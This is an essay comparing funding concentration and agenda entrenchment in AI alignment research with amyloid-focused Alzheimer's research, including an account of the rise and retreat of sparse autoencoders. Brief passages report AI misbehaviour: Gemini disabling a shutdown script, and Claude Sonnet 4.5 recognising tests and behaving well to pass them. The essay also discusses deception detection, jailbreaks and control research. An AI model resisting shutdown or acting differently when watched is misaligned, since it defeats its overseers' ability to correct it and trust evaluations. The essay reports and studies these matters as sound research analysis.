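Governments spend less than the largest philanthropies, as far as public figures show. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so not all of the money is public. In the United States, two federal research agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and related problems. The chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years,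 which is more than the published sums for either government programme.

Records of philanthropic grants are improving. Manifund's database, Trace, covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants by November 2026. But Manifund cautions that AI software assigned most of the labels describing each grant's purpose, and that some funders' totals are guesses. The database is therefore better for finding grants than for calculating how much each agenda receives.

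### How few people decide

Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams, or about $23 million in grants per person in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

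An unusual idea needs only two enthusiasts at Coefficient to get funded. That is an advantage over the NIH panels that judged Alzheimer's proposals, where one low score could keep such an idea from being funded. The disadvantage is that an applicant who fails to persuade the relevant grantmaker may have nowhere else to get a large grant.

Smaller funders consult more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 part-time recommenders in 2026, and about 40 others can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme with several donors, has 15 evaluators. But some people advise more than one funder. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund is a Lightcone evaluator. Funders that share advisers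 can make the same mistake, as drug companies could when they all consulted the same academics.

Small funders can still start work that a large one later expands. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people gave $143,000 in 2023 to launch Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside a model during training. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so it doesn't show how often such early grants succeed.

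### What Coefficient and its critics say

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding and had blind spots that other donors could correct. For example, it said it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that Zhang's fund had supported some of that work in the meantime.

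Coefficient also said it could usually point other donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would fund. One reason is that Good Ventures declines some projects Coefficient considers outstanding, such as certain conservative policy groups. Coefficient was appealing for donors, so it had a reason to make these opportunities sound good. But if the estimate is even roughly right, one couple's preferences leave some of the best projects short of money.

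Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives a different explanation for other gaps, mainly a lack of promising applications. A commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient had already funded most of them. One of its staff answered that such groups might be seeking other donors, might offer too little benefit for the extra money, or might be waiting for a review that Coefficient lacked the staff to do. A shortage of grantmakers' time may therefore explain part of the gaps, along with a shortage of good proposals.

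Other critics think Coefficient favours work that AI companies find comfortable. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development. She accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A refusal doesn't prove that motive, just as a rejected grant wouldn't prove bias against a critic of amyloid. The evidence that campaigning received little attention is stronger. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, and found that policy advocacy and communication were neglected.

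Some of the sources on Coefficient's influence also depend on its money. It funded Arb Research's review and is Transformer's main funder. Both disclose the funding, and Transformer printed Elmore's accusation.

### New money from Anthropic

Coefficient may not remain the largest donor for long. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer cites an estimate that each held about 1.8% of the company in early 2026, so the pledges amounted to roughly a tenth of its value, or about $38 billion at the time. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's value as $965 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $97 billion on paper if the founders' stakes had not shrunk. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide nearly $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

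Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The founders may prefer global health or other causes, and share prices can fall. Anthropic has more than 2,500 employees, according to Fortune (2026), and many of them will also have money to give. The article cites a report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

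Money from Anthropic would make the field less dependent on one couple but more dependent on the success of one company. The two groups of donors have close ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company's safety claims. Transformer warns that this could give one worldview even more influence.

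Nonprofits differ on whether to accept money from AI companies. METR, which evaluates advanced models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Astralis, a funder, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

### Where researchers work

In 2025, roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at about 70 organisations known for it, and the five largest employed about 30% of them. By this measure, employment is much less concentrated than philanthropy. But the 600 include only about 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whereas Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on training methods alone.

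The two figures differ mostly because they define alignment research differently. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is doing alignment research, but is also improving a product. If Arb Research's 500 people count as alignment researchers and mostly work at companies, AI companies employ about half of the field. Neither figure fully covers Chinese research groups or universities, where researchers may work on the same problems without calling it AI safety.

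### Many agendas of very different sizes

Arb Research's *Methodology* page divides the field into about 70 agendas. It groups work by similar methods and aims, or by who leads it and who collaborates, so another reviewer could reasonably arrive at 40 or 100. The number of people on each agenda is more informative, so the table adds up Arb Research's estimates of those numbers for four broad areas.

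| Area | People, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training models to behave well | over 500 |
| Interpretability | 380–930 |
| Oversight, including control and the monitoring of models' written reasoning | 35–230 |
| Theory | 15–75 |

These totals are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and counted anyone who works on several agendas more than once. The double counting is probably worst in interpretability, which they split into 14 entries. Even if half of interpretability's lowest total were duplicates, it would still have more than twice as many people as the highest total for theory.

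The table omits evaluations because the available figures for them count papers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website version of the review, lists 34 papers on testing what models can do, 13 on testing how well they act on their own and six on testing them for knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. Three organisations that specialise in evaluations, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had about 100 technical staff between them in 2025.

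The website also matches agendas to the problems they might help solve. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the problem that a system pursuing a goal has reason to resist being shut down or corrected. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the list of problems reflects one view of the field and an agenda with one researcher counts as much as one with hundreds.

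The largest donor has sometimes favoured one kind of work. An analysis cited in Longterm Wiki (2026) found that 68% of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. By 2026 Coefficient's largest grants supported more varied work. Resolution received its $160 million for alignment research. Redwood Research received more than $70 million over two years, partly for research on control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. Another $10 million went towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

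The field's funding is much more concentrated than its ideas, but a single decision by Coefficient can now change the balance between research agendas. Its grant to Resolution was almost as large as the $168 million it committed to all technical safety, security and training in 2024.

### How researchers gain standing

Prestige is harder to measure than money, but people often gain it through a few institutions. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people new to the field with established researchers, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some at leading AI companies. That figure doesn't measure how much the fellowship helped, since MATS selects people who already want such careers. Mentors tend to teach the methods they use, so the choice of mentors influences which agendas gain new researchers.

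Coefficient supports both MATS and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and makes small grants. In September 2026 Coefficient transferred its grant programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. A newcomer could therefore take a BlueDot course, win a MATS fellowship and join FAR.AI or Redwood Research, and Coefficient would have helped pay for every step. This funding has brought many people into a small field, but it also means Coefficient's view of which work is useful can influence researchers several times before they apply for a large grant.

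AI companies offer a different kind of standing, because they have the largest computing budgets and decide which outsiders may study a model before its release. Arb Research lists one such study, in which the nonprofit Transluce examined an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 model. Transluce's donors include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme. This connection shows how small the circle is, though not that the donation affected the research or the access. Companies do not generally publish the access requests they refuse, so outsiders can't tell whether they favour particular agendas or avoid their critics.

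Established organisations also advise funders on grants to others. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine groups, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, to comment on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Their advice isn't binding, but some of these groups work in the same field as the applicants.

The field's forums and conferences also have close ties to its funders and employers. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish and criticise ideas outside academic journals. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, launched Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for a 2026 conference on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied much of the field's early money. That was more than twice as many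 as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

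## Could a favoured alignment agenda become entrenched in the same way?

As in Alzheimer's research, a few people control much of the money in alignment research, but that doesn't show that a favoured agenda would survive bad results. The best evidence on whether one would comes from mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed kind of interpretability research. From 2023, many researchers in this area committed to one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and were then disappointed by it.

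### A tool for reading a network

The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the field's original ambition as specifying everything a network computes, perhaps as explicitly as an outline of a computer program. With such a specification, researchers could look for deception inside a model instead of guessing at it from the model's behaviour.

Single neurons seemed too hard to interpret because they could respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

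An SAE is a second network that tries to separate the patterns. It takes the numbers that describe the first network's activity at one point, x, and rewrites them as a much longer list of features, z, in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original numbers from the features. In a common version, training minimises this quantity:

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and no feature can be negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each feature would match something a person could name, such as a city or a programming error.

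In October 2023 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract readable features from a small language model, and other teams soon followed. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying how they work. But nobody had a list of a language model's true features to check the results against, so researchers mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed the model's internal activations with a given number of features. Like plaque removal, this measure was easy to improve, but nobody had shown that improving it produced what people wanted.

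### The results disappoint

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. They tried to use a chatbot's internal activity to detect harmful requests, even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safety training. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

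The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight and adds up the results. The team expected SAEs to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

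The team had trained the SAEs on ordinary text, which may have been the wrong data, but retraining them on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Roche had needed two more 27-month trials to test a similar excuse for gantenerumab's failure.

SAEs did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as formatting that differed between the harmful and harmless examples. But other groups had also reported poor results, and Smith and colleagues reasoned that a real breakthrough should have produced clear successes by then. They stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

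One of the outside studies they relied on, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match SAEs on several practical tasks. Two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a separate group, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

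In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticised the whole agenda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large networks are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person can follow, and that researchers should study broader patterns of activity instead. Hendrycks had helped develop a method of that kind, so he was also promoting a rival approach. Their objection went further than the SAE results, which showed only that one tool worked badly.

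In December 2025 the DeepMind team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, said the team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first and judge progress by practical tests. In one such test, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to discover it. The team also admitted that it would have made faster progress in 2024 if it had used such tests instead of measuring how well SAEs rebuilt a network's activity.

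The simplest way to explain a model's behaviour sometimes doesn't involve studying its internals. When Google's Gemini disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the instructions gave shutdown priority, it always complied.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of fully understanding networks, and now focuses more on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is less useful. Another is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models misbehaved. These reasons concern new demands on the team, so its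 account is weaker evidence than DeepMind's that bad results can change a research agenda.

### Did the field change course faster?

DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders 17 months after Anthropic's first results with them. By contrast, at least three years after the first large trials of amyloid drugs had failed, a third of the Alzheimer's drug pipeline still targeted amyloid.

This comparison makes alignment research look better than it should, because it sets one team against a whole field. Arb Research's *Reverse engineering* page estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on that agenda, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that SAE research was continuing there in June. Dropping a tool is also easier than dropping a theory. Most companies that abandoned beta-secretase drugs still believed in the amyloid hypothesis, and DeepMind still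 believed that studying a model's internals would help make it safer when it turned away from SAEs. The team conceded more with its December 2025 decision, but it still said it couldn't rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time.

Still, the change was fast, probably mainly because the researchers had less to lose. An abandoned SAE project wastes some months of work and computing time, whereas an abandoned late-stage drug programme can waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The DeepMind researchers also already had a better method, linear probes, whereas most alternatives to amyloid drugs had failed too. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists seldom give up a theory until they have another to replace it.

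### The mechanisms compared

Five mechanisms helped, or may have helped, to keep Alzheimer's research focused on amyloid. The table summarises the evidence for each in alignment research.

| Mechanism | Evidence in alignment research |
|---|---|
| A measurable stand-in replaces the goal | Documented |
| Reviewers come from the favoured approach | Plausible |
| Careers depend on the approach | Plausible, but absent in the best-known case |
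| Companies profit from one method | The interest is documented, its effect on research only plausible |
| Explanations absorb failure | Absent in DeepMind's SAE work, plausible elsewhere |

Tests of behaviour, like SAEs, can be a misleading stand-in. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern in the model's activity linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Unlike a brain scan, which can't change how much plaque a patient has, a test can change the behaviour it measures, so this kind of stand-in may become less reliable as models improve. However, Anthropic found the problem before release, whereas the FDA never found out whether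 its stand-in had worked for aducanumab.

AI agents could make the field more dependent on benchmark scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, which is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the tests. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. Other problems, such as supervising systems that outperform people, are much harder to score. If agents make benchmarked problems much easier to study, that work could crowd out research on the others, even if nobody decides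 they matter less.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, made a similar complaint about human researchers. It compared them to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park.

Bias among reviewers is harder to assess, because funders don't publish reviewers' scores of alignment proposals. People do move between the largest funder and the companies whose work it helps to shape. Carlsmith (2025) describes one such move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent almost seven years at the funder, where he led research into the beliefs behind its priorities. Such moves show close ties between the funder and the companies, but they don't show that anyone marked down a rival's proposal. There is also some evidence of openness, since reviewers for a leading machine-learning conference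 accepted Kantamneni and colleagues' critical study, and researchers can publish on the field's forums without a journal's approval.

Researchers may still get more negative results than they publish. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that few studies had reported SAEs failing at practical tasks. Either few people had tried such tasks or, as with Aβ∗56, those who failed had not reported it. The paper's researchers also had to resist their own hopes for SAEs. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that early successes kept disappearing when they compared SAEs with a strong simple method.

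Their careers don't seem to have suffered. Joshua Engels, the study's second author, co-wrote DeepMind's pragmatic statement. Subhash Kantamneni, its first author, joined Anthropic and became a joint first author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). That paper introduces a successor to SAEs that describes a network's activity in ordinary sentences. The field had apparently learned something from the earlier failure. Training still rewards accurate rebuilding of the network's activity, but the researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it.

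Two successful people are a small sample, and both worked in a part of the field where skills transfer easily, because someone who can examine a model's internals can use many tools. A nonprofit whose founders raised money for one theory would find it harder to announce that the theory was wrong.

AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer alignment methods that also improve their products. Interpretability has become commercially valuable too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying the interpretability startup Goodfire or working with it. A company might therefore overstate its method's promise, though there is no clear case of a commercial interest keeping a failed method in use. The danger would grow if auditors or regulators began to accept one method's results as proof of safety,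 because every company would then have a reason to aim for the same result.

The DeepMind team could also have explained away its failure. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the chatbot might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE had worked properly and the test was unfair. They decided that SAEs were the wrong tool either way, but conceded that it is extremely hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one. A team with more to lose could have used that uncertainty to justify several more years of work.

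### Quick experiments, but no final trial

Alignment researchers can often learn within days whether an idea works on current models. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time. Google DeepMind's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and drops it if it shows no promise. A team working at that pace could try 39 ideas one after another in the 18 months that the lecanemab trial lasted.

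But these experiments are run on today's systems, and the most important question is how far more capable ones will behave. Researchers can't yet test those. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, by contrast, is testing donanemab in the kind of people it is supposed to protect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones. His position is reasonable, but it means good results today can't settle the dispute. Bad results can't either, because a supporter can say that a method will work better on more capable models.

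Researchers may learn little from even a direct search for deception if it finds nothing. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as being optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, while warning that failure to do so "tells us little". Suppose one model in five is deceptive, and a tool flags 30% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. A flag raises the chance that a model is deceptive from 20% to about 88%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 15%. A field that relied on such a tool could collect many reassuring results and still know very little about which models were deceptive.

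Researchers are therefore likely to correct mistakes quickly where they can measure success on current models, as they could with SAEs, and much less likely to do so for beliefs about future models. The belief that today's training methods will keep working as models become more capable is mainly about future models, and institutions could protect it for years before any experiment contradicted it.

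Secrecy makes the problem worse. Anthropic's researchers can examine new models before anyone else, as well as private records of how those models were trained. Outsiders can't repeat such work on a closed model, whereas the laboratories that doubted Aβ∗56 could at least look for it in their own mice. Companies can make outside checks easier, as Anthropic did when it released trained versions of its sentence-writing tool for popular open models. But companies also choose which failures to publish. DeepMind published its SAE results as informal notes that it didn't think suitable for a paper, and another company could easily have withheld them.

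### Following fashion

A field that changes direction quickly can make the opposite mistake and abandon good ideas too soon. Sparse autoencoders became popular before anyone had shown that they were useful, which is a sign of fashion. Researchers had better evidence for retreating from them. But the two best-known company teams then moved away from the same long-term goal and towards the same kind of work, which was expected to produce results soon.

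Short trials are often an efficient way to find good ideas. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a good idea shows promise within two weeks 30% of the time and within ten weeks 90% of the time. In 100 weeks, a team could give 50 ideas two weeks each and expect to spot 1.5 good ones, or give ten ideas ten weeks each and expect to spot 0.9. With the shorter trials, the team finds more good ideas but discards 70% of the good ones it tries. If every team works this way, they will all tend to discard the ideas that take longest to show results.

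Some useful work has needed that longer period. Google DeepMind describes a project supervised by Lindsey that began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a pattern in the model's activity that they could test for practical uses. If they had insisted on a practical test from the start, the project might have made no progress. But DeepMind argues that most researchers shouldn't copy this approach, because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

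The ambitious programme has meanwhile gained a new defender in Nick Cammarata of Goodfire. He helped establish the idea of superposition, but in 2026 he argued that the idea was mostly mistaken. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says the early image model was hard to read mainly because of its design and the weak tools of the time. He reports that almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but that 99 to 100% do with later design improvements and the same size and training data. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was really detecting a V shape common to both. Africa (2026), summarising the work in *David Africa's Shortform*, adds that about 90% of the neurons Cammarata checked in one large language model seemed to have one main job.

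If he is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks that they could have read directly, and then began to give up on full understanding because the tools had failed. But his conclusion is a working hypothesis, and his employer would benefit if it were true. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Identifying what one neuron does is also only a small part of explaining a model, which would require showing how millions of neurons work together. Still, researchers can check his claim on open models with few resources, provided some of them remain interested in reverse engineering.

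### If there is little time

Some people would accept these losses because they think highly capable AI may arrive soon. Google DeepMind's team thinks this could plausibly happen within two to five years, so it particularly values research that produces results in that time. On this view, a method that needs 15 years would come too late, and a small field that divides its effort among dozens of agendas may finish none of them. Amyloid researchers made a similar argument when their budgets were small.

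The argument is sound only if the field can also be confident in the favourite. In the split-of-effort model described earlier, a field with little capacity (k = 1) should put all its effort into a theory that is 80% likely to be right, but only about 70% into one that is 60% likely. Alignment research has no favourite that deserves 80% confidence. Henry reports that Nanda himself doubts any current line of research, including interpretability, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

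That model also assumes that exactly one theory is true, which fits a dispute over the cause of a disease better than a choice between safety methods. A developer can simultaneously train an AI system to behave well, monitor its internal activity and restrict what it can do. Each method may catch failures that the others miss, so putting all resources into one loses more than it would if only one method could work.

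A short deadline also leaves less time to recover from a bad choice. Alzheimer's researchers took more than 20 years to get from a failed vaccine to two drugs with modest benefits, and alignment researchers may not have that long. They have good reason to prefer work that could help soon, but several quite different agendas could do that.

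## What keeps a research field open to alternatives, and at what cost?

Funders have tried several ways of supporting ideas that ordinary peer review would reject. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns who gets the money, because important discoveries are rare and take years to appear. If 2% of ordinary grants led to an important discovery and a better selection method raised that to 3%, an experiment would need about 3,800 grants under each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

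### Money reserved for other theories

A funder can set aside part of its budget for work that doesn't depend on the favourite theory. The US National Institute on Aging moved in this direction in 2014, when it began supporting AMP-AD, a programme that searches genetic data and brain tissue for new drug targets. In 2019 it added two TREAT-AD centres, which develop the tests and trial compounds that other laboratories need to study those targets. Britton, Wiley and colleagues (2025) report in *Agora* that researchers had nominated more than 950 targets by 2025. The Alliance for Aging Research (2024) describes a stricter set-aside, a funding call open only to early trials of drugs that target neither amyloid nor tau.

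The institute's own trials became more varied. Fortune's *Researchers may have found a drug that could delay Alzheimer’s symptoms* reports that the institute funded 14 drug trials in 2013, more than a third of them aimed at amyloid, and 68 by autumn 2024, about 18% of them aimed at amyloid. By these figures, amyloid trials rose from at least five to about 12. The institute could support other theories without cutting amyloid research, but only because its budget was growing quickly.

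The new targets have had less effect on drug development as a whole. *Beyond the streetlight* (Cary, Wiley and colleagues, 2026) compared 271 targets of drugs tested in Alzheimer's trials with a ranking of almost 25,000 genes by their links to the disease. Only 21 of the 271 were in the top 1%, and eight of those were parts of a single cell structure targeted by one diabetes drug, metformin. APP ranked second and APOE third, yet companies and universities had tested 36 drugs against APP or its products and only one against APOE.

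Some of the gap exists because many of these drugs entered development before the ranking did. The ranking is also an imperfect guide, because it is based partly on changes in dead patients' brains, which may be effects of the disease. Still, APP ranked near the top in a search of the whole genome, which gives amyloid's supporters some encouragement.

### Lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016) argued for this in *Research Funding*, saying that panels can't reliably rank good proposals, so trying to rank them leaves room for bias. An Australian analysis, reported by Wang (2026) in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, supports them. It found that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded if different reviewers had scored them.

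From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation compared jury selection with a lottery. In each round a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation then drew the same number at random from all the eligible ones. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. Women's share of the grants rose from one in six before the lottery to one in four. But publishing something is an easy standard to meet, and with so few projects the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

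Lotteries can also attract more applicants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The increase suggests people found the process fairer or easier, but it also gives reviewers more to read and lowers each applicant's chances.

A German foundation that funds university teaching avoids this problem by holding the lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines, invited 500 randomly chosen applicants to write full proposals, and funded 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, 2025) estimate that applying and reviewing cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone had been free to submit a full proposal. Applicants were almost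 evenly divided over whether they preferred this process.

A grant lottery would help a proposal that fell just below the funding line because of one hostile reviewer. It would do less for a theory that few people work on, because the winners reflect the mix of applications. If 90 of 100 eligible proposals concern amyloid, about 90% of the grants will too. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a simple draw can also fund a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one.

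### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It might have rescued Ruth Itzhaki's 2004 application on the herpes virus, which one of four reviewers scored 10 out of 10. The Villum Foundation in Denmark gives each panel member one ticket and hides applicants' names, which makes it harder to favour a friend. In the United States, one directorate of the National Science Foundation is piloting golden tickets, and a 2026 White House report recommends them, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*.

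Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that an AI conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year by taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores, the added papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for later citations than papers drawn at random. If it had instead added papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for average score, they would have ranked 1.1 points lower than random ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

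This suggests that a funder with money for a few more grants should fund the runners-up. Wang notes that when stimulus money let the US heart institute fund 165 grants below its usual cut-off, those grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as the ones above it.

But a reviewer with only one golden ticket may use it more carefully than they would give a high score. Wang also measured average citations, whereas tickets are meant to find rare successes. The study is therefore good evidence that tickets won't improve the average grant, but weak evidence about whether they would protect a neglected idea.

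### Several independent funders

An unusual idea has more chances of being funded when a field has more funders. Citeline's *Other Sources Fund Early-Stage Alzheimer’s Research As Pharma Favors Later Stages* reports that governments and nonprofits increasingly sponsor early Alzheimer's trials while drug companies concentrate on late ones.

The benefit of having several funders depends on whether they judge independently. Suppose each of four funders has a 20% chance of supporting a good but unusual idea. If they decide separately, there is a 59% chance that at least one will support it. If all four follow the same advisers, the chance stays at 20%. Bad ideas benefit too. If each funder has a 5% chance of supporting a bad idea, there is a 19% chance that at least one of four independent funders will support it. Applicants also have to write more applications.

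### Rules for stopping

A funder can make alternatives cheaper to try by deciding in advance when to give up on them. *Next‐generation Alzheimer's therapeutics* (Richardson, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the TREAT-AD centre in Indiana does this with three milestones. Its scientists first ask whether a target plausibly matters in the disease and whether a drug could act on it, and most of the hundreds of targets they consider fail. They then test whether the experiments work, and often find that they can't reproduce published results. Only targets that pass both checks reach the third and most expensive stage, in which chemists develop molecules that could lead to a drug.

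Rules like these stop work on one target or drug. They would not have ended the long run of amyloid failures, because every new antibody could start again at the first milestone. A rule for a whole theory would have to specify how many failures, and under what conditions, should reduce the theory's share of the budget.

Stopping rules can also mislead, as the interim calculation that ended Biogen's aducanumab trials may have done.

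### Tests that opponents design together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views agree in advance on an experiment and on what each possible result would mean. This makes it harder for the losing side to blame an auxiliary assumption afterwards. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this with neutral laboratories, which tested 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. The project took years, and its main benefit was a public record of which predictions had failed.

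Amyloid's supporters and critics could do the same cheaply with TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, because Lilly is already paying for the trial. Before the results arrive, each side could publish what length of delay in symptoms would change its mind.

### The case for concentrating

Spreading money across many ideas can leave the best one with too little, as the split-of-effort model showed for fields with little capacity. A late-stage Alzheimer's trial can't run on a tenth of its budget, so researchers may learn less from ten underfunded trials than from one fully funded trial.

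Amyloid research shows what a funder could lose by moving away from a theory too soon. Fortune describes a follow-up of people with inherited Alzheimer's mutations, in which 22 participants had taken amyloid-removing drugs for eight years on average. Their risk of developing symptoms was about half what it would otherwise have been. The finding needs a larger test, because the group is tiny and people who stay in a study that long may differ from those who leave. In March 2025, Randall Bateman, who leads the research, was waiting for an NIH grant to continue it because the Trump administration had cancelled the required reviews. The delay came from a general disruption at NIH, but a deliberate move away from amyloid could have had the same effect.

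Reserved funds can also sustain weak ideas. If 100 groups compete for 20 ordinary grants and ten compete for eight reserved ones, the success rate is 20% for ordinary grants and 80% for reserved ones. Researchers would then have a reason to present ordinary work as an alternative theory. A funder can limit this by leaving reserved money unspent when proposals are poor and requiring results before renewing a grant.

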